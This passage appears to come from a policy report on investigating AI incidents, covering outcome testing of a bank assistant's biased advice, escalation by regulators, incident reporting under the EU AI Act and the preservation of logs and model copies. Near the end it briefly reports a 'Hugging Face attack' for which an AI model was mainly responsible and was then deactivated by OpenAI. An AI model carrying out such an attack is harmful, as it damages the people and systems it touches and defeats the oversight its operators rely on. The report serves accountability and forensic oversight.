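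The last of these can be measured. In the bank's case, replacing the prompt line cut the bad advice from 620 cases per 1,000 to 50, compared with 40 for customers with permanent jobs. The share of the gap that disappeared is:

(620 − 50) ÷ (620 − 40) = 98%

The regulator can order the change and end its inquiry. If the count had fallen only to 600, just 3% of the gap would have disappeared and the bank's explanation would be inadequate. The regulator would then have a specific reason to ask the provider for training records and to test changes to the prompt and the fine-tuning together, before asking about internal components.

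The Apple Card inquiry went much the same way. The department tested the data in response to public complaints and found no reason in the results to demand the model's internal workings.

Escalation may never start if nobody complains, and the translator does not know what advice other customers received. Regulators therefore need to run some outcome tests without waiting for a complaint. New York's regulator conducts regular fair lending examinations of all the banks it charters. In the year before the Apple Card report, its examinations of other institutions found faults such as poor staff training and too much discretion for the employees who evaluate loan applications.

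Starting with routine records gives a dishonest firm time to prepare. If the possible harm is severe or the regulator suspects deception, it should secure copies of the logs and the model first and decide later how closely to examine them.

### Keeping the evidence

The strongest objection to escalation is that the evidence for the later stages may be gone by the time a regulator asks for it. A bank can overwrite a prompt in seconds, and a provider may delete saved versions of a model to free up space. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists inadequate audit trails among the failures that prevent forensic review of AI agents.

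Airliners carry flight recorders on every flight because nobody knows in advance which one will crash. Under international rules, investigators work to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, and the manufacturer's experts can take part without running the investigation. AI investigators have one advantage over aviation investigators, since they can run an exact copy of the system hundreds of times. But they can only do this if a copy exists, and the firm under investigation usually holds it.

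Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and normally no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

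The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authority before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. This protects evidence, but the provider also needs to stop the harm quickly. It can do both by saving a complete copy of the system before repairing it.

These duties cover only some cases. A credit-scoring model that unlawfully disadvantages women could cause a reportable incident, but the bank's assistant probably could not, because it is not high-risk. The provider is also the first to judge whether its system caused the incident, so the conflict of interest affects which incidents an authority hears about.

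The Act requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August. If it had deleted its transcripts after six months, the incident might never have been discovered. The Apple Card inquiry took 16 months from the first complaints to the final report.

A regulator could require firms to keep prompts, settings and model versions for years, but privacy is a reason not to keep every conversation that long. After an incident or a complaint, firms would have to stop deleting any relevant conversations.

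Investigators also need to be able to use the evidence a firm keeps. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it meant outside investigators could not question the model or rerun its decisions. A rule on preserving evidence should therefore require firms to keep a copy of the model that authorised investigators can run in isolation.
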